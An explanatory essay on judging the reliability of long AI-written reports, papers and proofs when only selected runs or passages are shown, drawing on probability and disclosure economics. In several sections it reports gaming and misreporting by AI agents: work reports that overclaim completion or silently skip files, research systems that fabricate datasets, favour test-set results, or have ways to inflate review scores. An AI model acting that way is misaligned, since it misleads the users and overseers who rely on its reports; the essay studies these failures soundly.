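# Checking long AI-generated documents when only the best parts are shown

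## Long AI-generated documents and what it means for one to be correct

A long AI-generated document is a text of several pages or more that a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has written with little or no human editing. Examples include market studies, literature reviews, scientific papers and mathematical proofs. The writer is usually an agent, meaning a language model that works through a task in many steps and can use tools such as a search engine or a computer on which it runs code. The public usually sees only a run that somebody picked out, an excerpt, or the agent's own summary, and has to guess how reliable the rest is. Readers may be guessing about different things, because people use "correct" in several senses when they describe a text with hundreds of statements.

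### The main kinds of document

The long AI-generated document that most people can try for themselves is the deep research report, which an AI system writes, with citations, after searching many sources on its own. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) presented a ChatGPT feature that would analyse hundreds of online sources and deliver a report within tens of minutes. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the user describes the outcome she needs and chooses the permitted sources, ChatGPT proposes a research plan, and the user can edit the plan or interrupt the search later. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) describes how, between plan and report, the agent breaks the question into smaller objectives and gathers and filters material for each. The reports can be very long. Google's *Deep Research preview* lists a maximum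 output of 65,536 tokens (word fragments) for its own agent, or nearly 50,000 words at the usual rate of about three-quarters of an English word per token.

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, a system that carries out the whole process of producing a machine learning paper, including the experiments. It proposes research ideas and discards those too close to the existing literature. It writes and runs the code for the experiments, taking notes after each one as in a lab journal. It then uses the notes and plots to fill in a blank conference template section by section, and searches a database of papers for citations over 20 rounds. A separate automated reviewer grades the result. Because the text comes from the notes and plots, a mistake in the notes can pass into the paper without any visible sign.

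A long proof is a chain of deductions in which every step has to follow from earlier steps or from known results. Producing one may involve no searching or experiments. A model can write a proof in ordinary mathematical prose, which a mathematician then has to read, or in a formal language such as Lean, where a program checks each step. Someone still has to confirm that the statement proved in the formal language is the intended theorem.

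Another kind of document is the work report, the message a programmer finds after leaving a coding agent with a task. It describes what the agent changed and tested. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) defines such a report as the agent's complete account of its work at a particular point in a conversation. The report may be only a few paragraphs long, but it stands in for an execution record (the log of tool calls, code and result files) that almost nobody reads. Longer documents also contain small work reports, such as a paper's statement of how many times an experiment ran or a literature review's count of the studies the agent read.

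### Four questions that people merge

Someone who asks whether a document is correct may want to know whether its claims are true, whether the cited sources support them, whether it describes the work that the agent actually did, or whether it is a good document: complete, relevant, well reasoned and readable. The answers can come apart within a single sentence. Suppose a doctor asks an agent to review the evidence on a blood-pressure drug, and the review contains this (invented) line:

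"We read all twelve trials, which show an average reduction of 9 mmHg (Okafor 2021)."

The average over the twelve trials may be 9 mmHg even if Okafor's paper is about dosage and gives no average. The number is then correct, but the citation doesn't support it. Or Okafor's paper may give 9 mmHg, but a later correction lowered the figure to 4, so the claim is false even though the cited paper supports it. Neither check covers the statement "we read all twelve trials", which is false if the log shows that the agent opened only seven files, even when the number is right. And if the doctor had asked whether the drug is safe in pregnancy, the sentence could pass all three checks and the review would still be of no use to her.

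Earlier benchmarks for deep research reports mostly graded qualities of the whole text, such as coverage and organisation. When they also tested facts, they usually checked only whether the cited sources supported the claims, which a program can do by opening a link and comparing two texts. In *DeepFact*, a study of how to fact-check such reports, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) object that this leaves out every claim without a citation, and that the cited source may itself be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. The grading instructions in *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for comparing reports, warn the automated judge that web addresses in a report do not prove factual support. Citation support is still worth checking, because a reader who can trace a claim can correct it, but it covers less than most readers want to know.

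*DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) graded 900 reports from nine commercial systems for quality and separately checked their factual statements. Manus had the highest share of correct statements, 82.3%, but the second-lowest quality score, 5.95 out of 10. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro Deep Research had the highest quality score, 8.51, and was also among the two best on facts, so a system can do well on both. Language models did both the quality grading and the fact-checking, and the quality grader was Gemini-2.5-Pro, which may have inflated the Google system's score. Even so, Manus's results suggest that a quality score can't replace a fact check.

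Yang and colleagues point out that an agent can report an unfinished task accurately or describe successful work falsely, so the accuracy of a report is also independent of whether the work succeeded. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) build on this distinction in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They define an agent as overclaiming when its final response asserts an action or a level of completion that evidence in its own context contradicts. This definition requires no assumptions about the agent's intentions.

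### Labels for claims

A claim is a statement in a document that a checker can find true or false. Headings, research questions, future plans and expressions of taste are not claims. A document also does not assert everything that appears in it. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tests agents by giving them files with fabricated findings. Its grading instructions count a report as wrong only if the report's own conclusion adopts the false finding. A report that quotes the finding in order to doubt it is not counted as wrong.

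Huang and colleagues label whole sentences. A sentence is supported when sources back every factual element in it, directly or by a valid inference, and no equally credible source contradicts any part. It is contradicted when a reliable source refutes even one element and no equally strong evidence backs that element. It is inconclusive when nothing refutes it but at least one element lacks adequate support. One of their reports recommended reinforcement learning (training a program by trial and error) as "the most promising approach" to scheduling construction projects under uncertainty. The expert found recent surveys that praised the method but none that showed it was better than the alternatives, so the sentence was labeled inconclusive.

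The rule is strict because a sentence's worst element determines its label. Another sentence correctly listed the question sets on which researchers had tested an agent and described how they graded it. It still got the label "contradictory" because it described one set as requiring several steps of reasoning, when specialists generally treat that set as single-step. A reader might forgive this error, and a checker who splits sentences into smaller claims would record several correct claims along with it, but Huang and colleagues count the whole sentence as one error.

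Other studies use different names for much the same three labels. Wang and colleagues, for example, use Right, Wrong and Unknown. How a study combines the labels matters more than their names. When Huang and colleagues score fact-checking programs, they merge contradicted and inconclusive sentences into one class, "unsupported", so many "unsupported" claims may be true. An error rate, the share of a document's checkable claims that are wrong or unsupported, is hard to interpret unless its publisher explains whether it includes inconclusive claims.

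### Where errors enter

Huang and colleagues used a pilot study of real reports to develop a taxonomy of errors with three stages: collecting sources, analysing them, and generalising from them.

At the collection stage, the agent can invent a source, attach a finding to the wrong one, or miss evidence it should have found. One report stated that 75% of American participants in the 2024 PILLAR trial preferred an injectable HIV-prevention drug to daily pills. The trial was still running, and the press release the report cited was about other studies. Similar preference rates do appear in the literature, so an expert who half-remembers the real figure will find the sentence plausible and can easily miss the error.

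Errors at the analysis stage occur when the agent has the right source but misreads it. A study of language learners found a strong correlation (0.798) between "achievement emotions", treated as a single quantity, and emotional engagement. The agent reported that hope and enjoyment went with higher engagement while anxiety reduced participation, although the study had not distinguished between these emotions.

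A generalisation error claims more than a finding supports. One report described a study of 245 users of the language app Duolingo in which perseverance, motivation and age were among the factors associated with better listening scores. Huang and colleagues changed a few words so that perseverance became the primary factor and the others hardly mattered. This was a planted error, a mistake that researchers put into a document to see how many reviewers find it.

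The taxonomy suits documents that summarise literature. Papers with experiments can also go wrong in other ways. Yamada and colleagues list incorrect implementations of the main idea among their system's common failures. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source systems of this type and found that both occasionally made up synthetic datasets, or used only part of the data they were given, without mentioning it in the paper. Looking up sources would not reveal either practice.

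### What length changes

The most obvious effect of length is that a document takes more work to check. According to Huang and colleagues, one deep research report can contain hundreds of checkable statements, and a single difficult one can take an expert hours to check. Even if 98% of the claims in a 300-claim report are right, six are wrong, and the reader does not know which ones.

A checker also cannot split the text into sentences and check each one separately. In expert writing, the source for a statement is often cited several sentences earlier or in an earlier section. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for expert-level reports, therefore uses a language model to trace each sentence back to the earlier sentences on which its meaning depends, and the sentence inherits their citations. Some claims make no sense without the surrounding report, because a phrase such as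 "this effect" or "the second group" refers to something two pages earlier.

Claims also differ in how much depends on them. Huang and colleagues grade importance from 5, a "backbone claim" without which the main conclusion collapses, down to 1 for irrelevant material. In a report on antibiotic resistance in farm soil, they planted an error by changing the frequency of resistance genes from about one per 1,000 bacterial cells to one in 300. Any risk estimate based on that figure would be roughly three times too high, even if every later step of the calculation were correct. An error rate would count this as one wrong claim, the same as a misspelt journal title. Proofs are the extreme case, because if one lemma (an intermediate result) is false, everything that relies on it is unproved, though the final theorem may still be true.

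Omissions are even harder to check. The taxonomy in *DeepFact* includes the case of a report that cites a clinical trial but ignores a larger meta-analysis (a pooled study of many trials) that contradicts it. Every sentence in such a report can be true and properly cited. To notice the gap, a checker needs some idea, from outside the document, of what it should contain. Han and colleagues therefore had a specialist list the content that an adequate report must cover for each task, and a second specialist review the list. This works for 50 prepared tasks, but a person who asks a deep research system about an unfamiliar subject has no such list, and companies advertise these systems for that use.

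### Three places where selection happens

Selection means showing some runs or passages and withholding others because of how good they look. As an example of selection among runs, Yamada and colleagues submitted three AI-written papers to a conference workshop, where one scored above the average acceptance threshold. They report manually filtering for the most promising outputs at each stage. Their final criteria were fit with the workshop's topic, code that correctly implemented the idea and ran without errors, and correct formatting. They add that without the filtering the system would have produced the same three papers along with others, at greater cost. That is a fair point about what the system can do, but a reader who wants to know how good its average paper is needs to know about the others. How much the reader can infer about them from the three depends on the number of attempts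 behind each paper shown.

People also select which passages of a document to show. Yamada and colleagues illustrate the successful paper with parts of its abstract, methods, results and references, labeled "selected sections". They also publish the complete paper in a supplement, so anyone can check whether the rest is as good. Readers usually can't do this when a press article or social media post shows one impressive paragraph.

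The third place is the system's own summary, where selection may happen before anyone reads the output. Luo and colleagues found that both systems they tested choose which experiments to report using an internal score that has access to test results, and that this score systematically favours experiments with strong test results even when the training or validation results are weak. Someone who publishes every paper from such a system is therefore still publishing a selection. A summary can also mislead readers by not mentioning what the system left unchecked. Smyth and colleagues asked agents to review sets of files small enough for each model to take in whole. In 774 of 1,140 runs the agent skipped at least one file, and in 213 of those the review neither claimed full coverage nor mentioned the gap.

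## What can be inferred from selected passages

One good paper or paragraph is weaker evidence about the rest if it was selected for being good. Elementary probability gives a rough idea of how much weaker. The numbers in the examples below are invented.

### Choosing among runs

Suppose each run of a system independently has a probability p of producing a good document. The chance that n runs all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one good document is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is 88% when p = 0.1 and n = 20. A developer whose system fails nine times out of ten will therefore usually have something good to show after 20 runs, while a customer who runs it once has a 10% chance of getting a good document. Even if only one run in a hundred succeeds, 300 runs yield at least one success 95% of the time.

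A reader might start out thinking that p is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. If the developer made one run and would have shown it whatever the outcome, a good document is five times as likely when p is 0.5, so the reader should raise her confidence in that value from 50% to 83%. If the developer made 20 runs and showed the best, a good document was almost certain if p is 0.5, but it was also 88% likely if p is 0.1, so her confidence should rise only to 53%. The document may be the same in both cases, so she can't tell which conclusion to draw without being told the number of attempts.

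The grade that comes with a chosen document also tends to be too high. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes the same effect in auctions, where economists call it the winner's curse. A bidder is more likely to win when he has overestimated the object's value, so winners overestimate on average. If 20 documents are equally good and a reviewer's grades scatter around 5 out of 10 with a standard deviation of 1, the highest grade will be about 6.9 on average. A second reviewer who grades the winning document without knowing its history would give it about 5 on average.

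### Choosing among passages

A document with 200 claims, each with an independent 5% chance of being wrong, will contain about ten wrong claims. Dividing it into passages of six claims gives 33 passages, with two claims left over. The probability that all six claims in a passage are right is 0.95^6, or about 0.74, so about 24 of the 33 passages will have no errors. The probability that the whole document has no errors is 0.95^200, or about 0.00004, so a system with this error rate would have to write more than 28,000 such documents, on average, to produce one without an error.

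A publicist who wants an accurate paragraph from this document therefore has about two dozen to choose from. She doesn't need to know where the errors are, because a paragraph she picks at random will be accurate about three times out of four.

Suppose a reader sees a passage with no errors and wants to infer whether the document's error rate is 1% or 20%. A random passage of six claims is clean with probability 0.94 at the lower rate and 0.26 at the higher rate. A clean random passage is thus 3.6 times as likely at the lower rate, which is moderate evidence from only six claims. If somebody searched the document for its best passage, the relevant probability is that at least one of the 33 passages is clean. That probability is nearly 1 at both rates, so a clean passage chosen this way is almost no evidence for either rate.

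| Error rate | A random passage is clean | Clean passages expected among 33 | At least one passage is clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | 31 | over 0.9999 |
| 5% | 0.74 | 24 | over 0.9999 |
| 20% | 0.26 | 9 | over 0.9999 |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.41 |

Milgrom calls a signal neutral if it is equally likely at every level of quality, so a neutral signal should not change a person's beliefs. For error rates between 1% and 20%, a clean passage chosen as the best of 33 is very nearly neutral. It is some evidence that the system doesn't get half its claims wrong, since a system that bad would often fail to produce one clean passage. But if the publicist can search 20 documents, she has 660 passages to choose from, and even that system will almost certainly supply a clean one.

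Selected evidence can sometimes be informative. In one of Milgrom's models, a salesman has N pieces of data about his product and the buyer can take in only k of them. The salesman shows the k most favourable, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one he showed. She still learns something, because the best few of N results tend to be better for a better product. But a short passage can't have fewer than zero errors, so once every plausible system can produce an error-free passage somewhere in the document, the best passage no longer separates good systems from bad ones. Milgrom's buyer also knows N. Milgrom mentions but doesn't explore the case where the buyer can't verify N, which is roughly the position of a reader who doesn't know how many runs or passages the publicist looked at.

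Longer excerpts are much better evidence. If the publicist has to show 60 consecutive claims, and the document contains only three non-overlapping excerpts of that length, the probability that she can find an error-free one is 0.91 at an error rate of 1%, 0.13 at 5%, and almost zero at 20%.

Why the publicist chose a passage also matters. Suppose the publicist picked a paragraph for its style, without knowing which of its claims were true, and style is unrelated to accuracy. If a checker later finds all six claims correct, that result is as informative as it would be for a random passage. But a reader can seldom confirm that the choice was unrelated to accuracy, and the qualities that attract a publicist, such as a surprising finding or a precise number, may well be associated with more errors.

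### When errors cluster

These calculations assume that each claim is right or wrong independently of the others, but errors in real documents often have a common cause. If the agent misreads a source, every sentence that relies on that source may be wrong. In the farm-soil report discussed earlier, one altered gene frequency would have distorted every risk estimate calculated from it.

Suppose, as an extreme case of clustering, that each passage of six claims is either entirely right or entirely wrong, with a 5% chance of being wrong. The document still contains about ten wrong claims on average, but about 31 of the 33 passages are now clean, and the chance that the whole document is clean rises from 0.00004 to 0.18. Clustering also makes each clean passage less informative, because its six claims count as only one independent observation. A randomly chosen passage is only 1.24 times as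 likely to be clean at an error rate of 1% as at 20%, compared with 3.6 times when errors are independent.

Errors can also be concentrated in particular sections. Suppose half the claims in a paper are background, with 1% wrong, and the other half are experimental results, with 9% wrong. The average is still 5%, but a random passage from the background has no errors 94% of the time, compared with 57% for one from the results. A reader who has seen only the introduction has therefore learned very little about the results.

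Choosing among runs becomes far more effective when error rates differ between documents. If half of a system's documents have an error rate of 1% and half have 9%, about 7% of all its documents contain no errors, assuming errors within each document are independent. A developer with 20 drafts can then expect at least one to be free of errors, even though the average error rate is unchanged.

### One success as an existence proof

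A developer can reply that a demonstration is meant as an existence proof, which shows that something is possible by producing an instance of it, and not as a sample. If someone claims that no AI system can write a paper that passes peer review, one such paper refutes the claim, however many failed papers came before it. Similarly, a runner's world record counts no matter how many attempts she needed.

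I think this defence is sound for the claim "the system can do this once", provided somebody has checked the item on display. Without a check, the demonstration shows only that the system can produce something that looks right. Suppose 1% of a system's mathematical proofs are correct, 5% are wrong but convincing enough to pass a quick reading, and the rest are obviously wrong. After 100 runs, the developer can expect one correct proof and five convincing wrong ones. If it publishes a proof that passed the quick reading, that proof has only a one in six chance of being correct. More runs don't improve these odds, because they add correct and convincing wrong proofs in the same proportion.

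The check also has to cover everything being claimed about the system. Six correct claims prove that the system can write a correct paragraph, but not that it can write a correct 200-claim report. At a 5% error rate with independent errors, a report of that length would almost always contain at least one error. And if a person read 20 drafts to find the good one, the demonstration shows that the system and that person can produce a good document together.

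How much it helps a customer to know that a system can produce good output depends largely on whether she can check the output easily. A mathematician who has a formal statement of her theorem can run the system until a program accepts a proof. If each run succeeds with probability p = 0.1, she needs ten runs on average, and the nine failures use up only time and computing power. A person who commissions a market study has no such program. She will probably run the system once and use what she gets, so she needs to know p, and knowing only that it is above zero helps her little.

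The defence fails for the claim "the system usually does this", because a system with p = 0.1 and one with p = 0.5 can both easily produce the exhibit. But a selected document can be strong evidence of a low error rate if errors are independent. Suppose a checker finds no errors in a full 200-claim document, which the developer chose from only 20 drafts. A system with a 1% error rate would produce at least one flawless draft among the 20 with probability 0.94, compared with 0.0007 for a system with a 5% rate. If errors come in whole passages, as in the extreme case above, the probability for the 5% system rises to 0.98, and the flawless document is then very weak evidence of a low error rate.

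### Why silence can count as bad news

Readers would not need these inferences if the developer published an error rate. When it doesn't, they can ask whether the missing number is itself a bad sign. Economists have studied a similar question in the theory of voluntary disclosure, which covers sellers who know more about their products than buyers do.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the basic argument with a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller knows the exact number. The seller may stay silent or make a vague statement, but he can't lie. Suppose he says that the box contains at least six apples. Buyers should conclude that it contains exactly six, because with seven he could have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they should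 conclude that the box is empty. The seller foresees this, so he states the true number.

This process is usually called unravelling. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would pay for an average box. The seller with 100 apples would then gain by disclosing, which lowers the average among the silent sellers. Now the seller with 99 apples is better off disclosing, then the one with 98, and so on until only the empty box is left. Grossman's result is stronger, because it also holds for a monopolist, who has no competitors to compare himself with. It holds because buyers expect the worst quality consistent with whatever he discloses.

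Milgrom reaches the same conclusion with a short argument about averages. A seller can always get the price his product deserves by disclosing everything, so he won't accept less by being vague. This means buyers never undervalue a product. But buyers who understand the seller's strategy are right on average, so they can't overvalue some products without undervaluing others. Since they undervalue none, they value every product correctly, and every seller gets the price he would have got from full disclosure.

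The argument needs strong assumptions. Disclosure has to be free, and buyers have to think about why information is missing and be able to verify whatever the seller discloses. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to verify. Milgrom points out that the buyers in his model can in effect also verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", so they notice any concealment.

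### When silence is weaker evidence

*Discretionary Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 1983) examines what happens when disclosure has a cost. For example, suppose that a developer's accuracy score is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, that the developer earns one dollar for each point readers credit it with, and that publishing the score costs ten dollars. Developers with scores below 20 will stay silent, and readers who know this will credit them with the group's average, which is 10. A developer that scored exactly 20 gets 10 dollars either way, because publishing would earn it 20 dollars and cost 10.

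In this example, silence still suggests a low score, but no longer the lowest possible one. If publishing costs 30 dollars, every developer who scores below 60 stays silent, so readers should estimate a silent developer's score at 30. If publishing costs 50 dollars or more, even the best developer gains nothing from it, so readers who see no score should keep their original estimate of 50.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers sometimes withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change their firm's share price but not its future earnings. One of his explanations is that shareholders can't tell whether a manager has any information, since a manager who has none can't easily prove it. A manager with bad news can therefore keep quiet and pass for one who has no news.

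In the accuracy-score example, suppose that publication is free but only half of all developers have measured their score, and readers can't tell which half. Developers that have measured it will publish scores above about 41 and withhold the rest. Readers should then credit a silent developer with about 41 points, not far below the 50 they would have assumed before noticing the silence. The more confident readers are that a developer has measured its score, the lower the score they should infer from silence. The inferred score is 49 if only 10% of developers have measured theirs, 24 if 90% have, and zero if all have.

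### Applying the theory to unpublished error rates

None of these economists wrote about AI-generated documents, but their models suggest that a missing error rate is usually weak evidence of a high one. Checking every claim takes expert time, and journalists and competitors can quote the published result, so a developer with a low error rate may still not publish it. Outsiders also seldom know whether the developer has done such a check. A developer that has never measured its error rate differs from Verrecchia's sellers, who already know their quality and pay only to reveal it.

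Missing evidence should worry readers more when it would have been easy to provide. If a company published an error rate for its previous system but not for its new one, it has already shown that the measurement is practical. Readers should also worry more when a formal proof is published without the file others need to run the proof checker, because sharing that file takes almost no effort. I would also be more suspicious of a company that advertises careful internal fact-checking but doesn't publish the results, since it has told readers that they exist.

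The reasoning in Grossman's apple example can also be applied to vague figures. If a developer says that "over 90%" of the claims in its reports are accurate, a cautious reader should assume the figure is close to 90%. If the developer doesn't explain what "accurate" means, the reader should assume the least demanding meaning that fits, for example that the cited sources support the claims, whether or not the claims are true.

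This scepticism puts pressure on developers only if many readers share it. A developer loses nothing by omitting an error rate if readers don't notice, and readers impressed by a fluent paragraph may not think to ask for the error rate.

Scientists' disclosure of their own AI use is a related case, although it concerns who wrote a text rather than how many errors it contains. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that only 1.5% of medical manuscripts disclose the involvement of a language model, and that revealing AI assistance lowers a manuscript's perceived quality by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. Disclosure thus puts authors at a disadvantage, as in Verrecchia's model. Readers also can't tell whether a silent author had anything to disclose, as in Dye's model, because authors who used no AI are silent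 too. Castellacci and colleagues conclude that voluntary norms can't solve the problem, since disclosure hurts the author but benefits the research system as a whole. They favour mandatory, standardised and verifiable disclosure.

Grossman also considers products whose quality is too expensive to describe or verify. A car maker can't easily prove that it builds its cars well, but it can offer a warranty against breakdowns, and buyers can treat an incomplete warranty as a warning. A developer could similarly promise to pay for every wrong claim that a customer finds in a report. But a customer who would notice a car breaking down may never notice a false statement on page 30. Such a warranty would cost the developer little if customers rarely checked, so the offer alone doesn't prove that the report is accurate.

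The accuracy scores that developers publish may also be a selection. In the example where half of all developers have measured their accuracy, the published scores run from about 41 to 100 and average 71, although the average over all developers is 50. Someone who collected only the published scores would considerably overestimate the accuracy of AI-written documents, even if every score were correct.

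## What published demonstrations report about errors

Developers of AI systems differ in how much they disclose about a demonstration. Some state how many attempts it took or publish their failures, and outsiders have sometimes checked the output. In an early example from February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that continues whatever text a user gives it, and showed a story it had generated from a two-sentence prompt about scientists who discover English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. *In the wake of Ovid's unicorn*, a later scholarly text, puts the number of attempts at ten. It is unclear from that number whether the first nine were unusable or somebody picked the best of ten. The story OpenAI showed still contains a contradiction, since it describes the unicorns as "four-horned".

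OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) also reported that GPT-2 wrote reasonable samples about half the time on subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, and could do badly on technical ones. OpenAI said in a footnote that staff had chosen the samples by hand but believed they were fairly representative. Three months later, the company released about 250,000 outputs for each combination of model size and sampling method, so outsiders could test that belief. However, readers only had to judge whether these samples were coherent, which would not be enough to tell whether a scientific paper was correct.

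### The AI Scientist's workshop papers

The developers of The AI Scientist sent three of its papers to a conference workshop, selecting them from a much larger pool for which Yamada and colleagues publish the numbers. For each paper, the team picked one idea, then one of several experimental attempts at it, then one of several write-ups.

| Paper | Ideas | Experimental attempts | Write-ups | Workshop result |
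|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularization | 25 | 8 | 24 | Above the acceptance threshold |
| Label noise calibration | same 25 | 6 | 7 | Below it |
| Pest detection | 136 | 16 | 6 | Below it |

The totals are 161 ideas, 30 experimental attempts and 37 write-ups. If none of the 34 unsubmitted write-ups would have passed review, the system's success rate was one in 37. If they were as good as the three submitted papers, it was about one in three. Yamada and colleagues describe the other outputs as lower in quality, and their rejected write-ups had faults such as broken citations and missing figures, so one in three is probably too high. However, 24 of the write-ups cover the same idea, so they are not independent papers, and several of them might have passed.

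The workshop accepted about 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. The successful paper's three scores averaged 6.33 out of 10, which put it in the top 45% of submissions. The team withdrew it after review, as it had agreed with the organisers beforehand. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), the team's earlier preprint, adds that reviewers knew some of the 43 submissions might be AI-generated and could decline to review such papers. The reviewers who stayed may therefore have been more open to AI-written work than the average reviewer, although nobody measured this.

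The developers later inspected the successful paper and its code. The paper reports that adding a certain penalty during training did not help a neural network handle new arithmetic expressions. The code had generated the training and test examples at random from the same source without checking for duplicates, and about 57% of the test set also appeared in the training set. A test is supposed to use examples the network has not seen, so Yamada and colleagues warn that the overlap could affect the reliability of the results. The paper also credits the LSTM, a well-known type of network, to a 2016 textbook instead of the 1997 article that introduced it.

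Yamada and colleagues reprint two of the three workshop reviews. Neither mentions the overlap, which a reviewer could hardly have found without examining the code. One reviewer seems to have misunderstood the method. This reviewer's summary describes a penalty on the network's hidden states (its internal memory), but the penalty actually applied to the input embeddings (the numbers that represent each input symbol). The developers say the paper might mislead readers on this point. The same reviewer gave the highest score, 7, and was "confident but not absolutely certain". The other reviewer ticked a box to say they had quite likely not understood central parts of the paper. The acceptance is good evidence that the system can write a paper that satisfies workshop reviewers, but much weaker evidence that the experiments were sound.

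The developers published both average and top scores for an older version of The AI Scientist, which starts from experimental code that a person has written. On the topic where it did best, the system used the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5 to turn 51 ideas into 25 complete papers. An automated reviewer gave these papers an average score of 3.4 and a top score of 5, on a scale where 4 means "borderline reject" and 5 means "borderline accept". A reader who saw only the top paper would think the system was close to the standard of a major conference, but its average paper was clearly below that standard.

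The developers also analyzed one of the older version's better papers, on a method for generating images or other data from noise. The numbers in its main table matched the experimental logs exactly. However, the paper named the wrong model of graphics processor, since the agent had no way of knowing which one was used, and it reported a "3.3% improvement" where an error measure had risen from 0.090 to 0.093. After listing such failures, Yamada and colleagues recommend against taking the scientific content of the system's papers at face value. They suggest treating the papers as hints about ideas for researchers to follow up.

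### Outside tests of The AI Scientist

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, tested the older version independently. They asked it to find ways to save energy in recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. They supplied two ideas, and the system added ten. It labeled all twelve novel, although several were established techniques. Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors, and the system wrote a paper about each of the remaining seven.

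Four of the seven papers contained wrong or invented numbers. Four had structural faults such as missing figures, repeated material or a section containing only the placeholder "Conclusions Here". The median paper cited five sources, and only five of the 34 citations across all the papers were from 2020 or later. One paper claimed success in designing an energy-efficient algorithm because training time had fallen from 116 to 115 seconds. It didn't discuss whether a one-second difference was meaningful or mention that memory use had gone up.

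One instructive failure involved cross-validation, a way of estimating a model's accuracy by repeatedly training it on part of the data and testing it on the rest. One idea supplied to the system was to save energy by using fewer repetitions. The system planned to compare two, three, four and five repetitions, but its code used two every time. It also didn't rerun the standard method for comparison. The results made the energy-saving method look more accurate than the standard one. Beel and colleagues consider this impossible by design, since the method can only save energy. A reader who knew the subject might notice that the conclusion was odd, but would need the code to find out why.

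These results come from an earlier system, an older language model (GPT-4o) and one small dataset, so they aren't an estimate of the workshop papers' error rate. If four of only seven papers have wrong numbers, the true share for papers of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 90%. But Beel and colleagues report on every paper the system wrote in their experiments, so these seven weren't selected for quality.

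The newer version may also have a selection problem at the planning stage. Luo and colleagues had it generate 1,000 research ideas without running the experiments, then repeated this after giving it information on the best published scores for the available benchmarks (standard test sets). Without the scores, the system specified benchmarks for 308 ideas, and its choices were spread fairly evenly across levels of difficulty. With the scores, it specified benchmarks for 350 ideas and clearly favoured those with high published scores, which tend to be easier. A paper based on such a plan can report every number correctly and still make its method look better than it is.

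*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka et al., 2025) describes a system that starts from one published paper and its code and tries to improve on the method. An automated reviewer gave the system's papers an average score of 5.75, compared with 2.75 to 3.30 for earlier systems. The developers still looked for fabricated content themselves, submitted papers to a venue for AI-written research, and published the problems they encountered. These include ways to raise review scores artificially, unreliable citations, misinterpreted results, and fabricated descriptions that are hard to detect.

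The system keeps revising a method until its results beat those of the original paper, for up to 50 rounds. If none of the revisions is a real improvement, but each has an independent 5% chance of beating the original by luck, the chance that at least one of 50 does so is 92%. The final paper could then report an improvement that would disappear on new data, unless the developers test the finished method on data not used in the search. A reader who knows only that one run produced one paper would underestimate the number of attempts, because each round within the run counts as one.

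### First Proof

A proof is in some ways easier to check than an experimental paper, because everything needed to judge it should be on the page. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians posted ten research questions to test AI systems. They already had the answers but hadn't published them, so they posted them in encrypted form and planned to reveal them later. *First Proof* (2026) explains that existing tests mostly used contest questions, which differ from research problems. The ten questions cover only the last and best-defined stage of research, after someone has worked out exactly what needs proving.

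According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, the organisers also tested AI models on the problems. The models wrote confident proofs for all ten, but only two were correct, so a reader could not use confidence to judge which proofs to trust. A nearly identical proof already existed for one of those two. For another problem, an archived copy of a website contained a sketch of the proof, but the models still failed to fill in the gaps.

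OpenAI published its attempts at all ten First Proof problems. Its chief scientist said that he and his colleagues believed six had "a high chance of being correct". Publishing the other four was useful because readers could see the whole set, not only the proofs the company trusted. Mathematicians pointed to possible holes in at least one of the six, and experts later judged one of the six wrong. OpenAI's models had also worked for a week with feedback from human mathematicians, although First Proof's rules excluded human mathematical input. Scientific American described most of the submissions from all participants as "very convincing nonsense".

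The organisers treated the first batch as an experiment and didn't grade the answers, so it had no official score. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes the formal benchmark they designed next, which they tested and graded between March and June 2026. Four systems attempted ten new problems. There were 39 submissions because a technical failure left one system without an answer to one problem, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI systems for mathematics. At least two referees who knew the field reviewed each submission. The organisers released the proofs, the systems' settings and reported costs, and the referees' reasons. The survey discloses a conflict of interest, as nine of its authors had developed or led one of the four systems.

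*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses some of the referees' reports to build a test for programs that check proofs. The researchers dropped one system whose proofs each contained many errors. The other three systems had submitted 29 or 30 proofs in total, and the researchers kept only the 16 on which the referees agreed. That only about half remained suggests that specialists often disagree about such proofs. Three of the 16 were correct, but this is not a success rate because the proofs had been filtered. The referees had found 24 distinct errors in the other 13, or nearly two per proof.

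The organisers released the third batch, which had stricter rules, on 14 October 2026. Each of five systems had one attempt and 24 hours to solve ten problems without human help. Referees scored each proof on a scale from −1 to 1. A wrong proof could receive a negative score, which reflects the time a reader wastes on it, while a blank answer or an openly acknowledged partial result received zero. If a correct proof earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, submitting a proof raises a system's expected score only if the proof is more than 50% likely to be correct.

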